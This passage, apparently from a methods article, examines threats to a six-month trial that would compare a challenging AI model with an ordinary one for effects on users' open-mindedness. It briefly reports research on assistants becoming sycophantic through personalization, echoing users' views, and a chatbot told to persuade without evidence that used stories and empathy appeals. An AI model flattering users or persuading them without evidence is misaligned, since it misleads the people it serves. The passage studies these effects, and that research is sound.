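Some participants may also let an AI fill in the survey. A language model would probably choose the approved answers on an open-mindedness questionnaire, and it might do well on argument-rating tasks too. If 10 percent of an AI group did this, against 4 percent of a group without AI, and the model's answers scored one standard deviation higher than people's, the cheating alone would raise the AI group's average score by 0.06 standard deviations relative to the other group's. In a trial of two assistants, equal rates of cheating could still bias the result if the challenging assistant described itself as more open-minded than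 the ordinary one.

Costello and colleagues began both experiments with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots, and used a language model to flag written answers that looked incoherent, careless or AI-generated. But a CAPTCHA won't stop a person from pasting the questions into ChatGPT, and the check on written answers can't be applied to ratings. It would help to include a few written answers in every survey and to hold a supervised session for a random subset of participants. Researchers should fix the rules for excluding people in advance and apply them without knowing who is in which group. Otherwise, a detector that wrongly flags careful, balanced writing as AI output might remove the people who had become more open-minded.

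### Assistants that change during the trial

Companies replace their models every few months, so a six-month trial may begin with one model and end with another. Costello and colleagues used GPT-4 in their first experiment and GPT-5.2 in their second. The usual conversation reduced conspiracy belief by nearly four points more in the second experiment, though the participants and some procedures also differed, so the new model may not account for all of that difference. The two chatbots clearly argued differently, however. Claims based on logical inference, such as the difficulty of keeping thousands of people quiet for 50 years, rose from about 4 to 16 percent of the chatbots' factual claims.

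An update can also make the two assistants more alike. Suppose the challenging one offers opposing evidence in 60 percent of its replies and the ordinary one in 20 percent. After three months, halfway through the trial, an update raises the ordinary one's share to 50 percent. The gap falls from 40 percentage points to 10 and averages 25 over the whole trial. If the effect is proportional to the gap, a true effect of 0.10 would appear as about 0.06.

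The three-week trial avoided this by using one dated version of GPT-4o throughout, but that model was already more than a year old when the experiments began in January 2026. For a six-month study, a sensible compromise is to let the models change but switch both groups on the same day, and to send both assistants the same few hundred test questions every month to track how much the assistants differ.

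Memory can change how an assistant behaves even when the model stays the same. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study of two such changes, becoming overly agreeable and echoing the user's viewpoint. The researchers had found no earlier work on sycophancy over long-term use. None of the chatbots in the three-week trial remembered earlier conversations, so the trial may understate the effect of a flattering assistant that does. In a longer trial, memory could also weaken the treatment if the challenging assistant adapted to a user who hates being challenged. Rating a sample of conversations every month would show whether this was happening.

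Users can also weaken the treatment by changing what they talk about. Someone whose assistant keeps disputing his politics may stop discussing politics with it. Over time, the group given a challenging assistant might have fewer conversations in which open-mindedness matters, which would shrink any effect. Comparing only people who discussed politics would undo the random assignment, because the assistant influenced who those people are. Researchers should report which topics each group discussed as an outcome, and could also assign everyone a few conversations on set topics.

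### Instructions that change too much

Researchers usually create a style of assistant by giving a model written instructions, which tend to change more than one aspect of its behavior. When Costello and colleagues told a chatbot to persuade people without evidence, it also told many more stories and made more appeals to empathy. When they told it to inform people and not to persuade them, it presented about as much evidence as before but became much less friendly. An assistant told to volunteer opposing evidence might also become colder or more long-winded. If its users became more open-minded, the researchers wouldn't know which change was responsible.

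The instructed chatbot may also be unlike any product that people use. In the three-week trial, a second step removed validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies, while the challenging one received a hidden exchange in which a user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions. Comparing these versions is useful, but it doesn't measure the effects of an ordinary assistant. If the effects of flattery increase steadily with the amount, testing a very sycophantic chatbot will overestimate the harm done by real products, but if users distrust obvious flattery, such a chatbot may do less harm than a subtler one. Adding a group that uses an unmodified commercial assistant would make the results easier to apply, and rating a sample of every group's conversations for length, warmth and use of evidence would show what the instructions had changed.

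### Averages that hide opposite effects

An assistant might make half of its users more open-minded by 0.20 standard deviations and the other half less so by the same amount. The trial would correctly find an average effect of zero, but readers would be wrong to conclude that the assistant had no effect on anyone.

If the half of the sample who trust AI gain 0.20 and the half who don't lose 0.20, the standard deviation of the final scores would rise by only about 2 percent, which is too little to detect with 800 people per group. Researchers would be far more likely to detect these opposite changes if they knew in advance who might respond differently. If they compared people who trust AI with people who don't, the difference would be more than five times its standard error.

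Searching after a trial for groups that responded differently is risky. Costello and colleagues found that the conversation in their second experiment worked much better on women than on men, by 8.3 points (p = 0.003). This difference did not appear in their first experiment or in either of their 2024 experiments. Researchers should therefore specify two or three characteristics before a trial begins, such as trust in AI and baseline actively open-minded thinking (AOT), and treat any other pattern as a hypothesis to test in the next trial.

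### Mistaking a new belief for an open mind

A persuasive assistant will change some of its users' beliefs. If researchers measure open-mindedness by counting those changes, they will conclude that the assistant made its users more open-minded, even if the users are just gullible. Asking people how willing they are to reconsider a topic they have just discussed has a milder version of the same problem.

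A lasting change in belief is no better evidence of a change in open-mindedness than a brief one. Costello and colleagues (2024) reported that a fall in conspiracy belief persisted for two months, but they detected no difference in actively open-minded thinking (AOT).

The remedy is to use the task with strong and weak arguments, on topics that participants haven't discussed with the assistant. Usage records can confirm that they haven't, at least with the assigned assistant.

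### Which threats matter most

The table ranks the threats by how much damage they would probably do to the six-month trial if researchers took no precautions. The order is a judgment, because nobody has measured most of these biases over such a long period.

| Threat | Likely direction | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Belief change mistaken for openness | Makes persuasive assistants look good | Strong and weak arguments on undiscussed topics |
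| Demand effects | Usually favour the challenging assistant, but can backfire | Hidden purpose, unrelated follow-up survey, tasks |
| Different people leaving each group | Either way, by up to 0.2 in the example above | Baseline scores of those who left; payment for the last survey |
| Response shift | Hides gains from the challenging assistant | Tasks, ratings of a fictional person, retrospective pretest |
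| Use of other assistants | Towards zero | Records of all AI use |
| Model updates and memory | Often towards zero, but memory can increase flattery | Monthly test questions and rated conversations |
| Instructions unlike real products | Either way | A group with an unmodified assistant |
| Opposite effects in different users | Average near zero | A few characteristics named in advance |
| AI-written survey answers | Probably raise scores where AI is most used | Written answers and a supervised subset |
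| Statements that change meaning | Either way | Invariance tests across months and groups |
| Different topics in each group | Probably towards zero | Some set topics for everyone |
| Repeated testing | Mostly cancels out | Fewer surveys for a random half |
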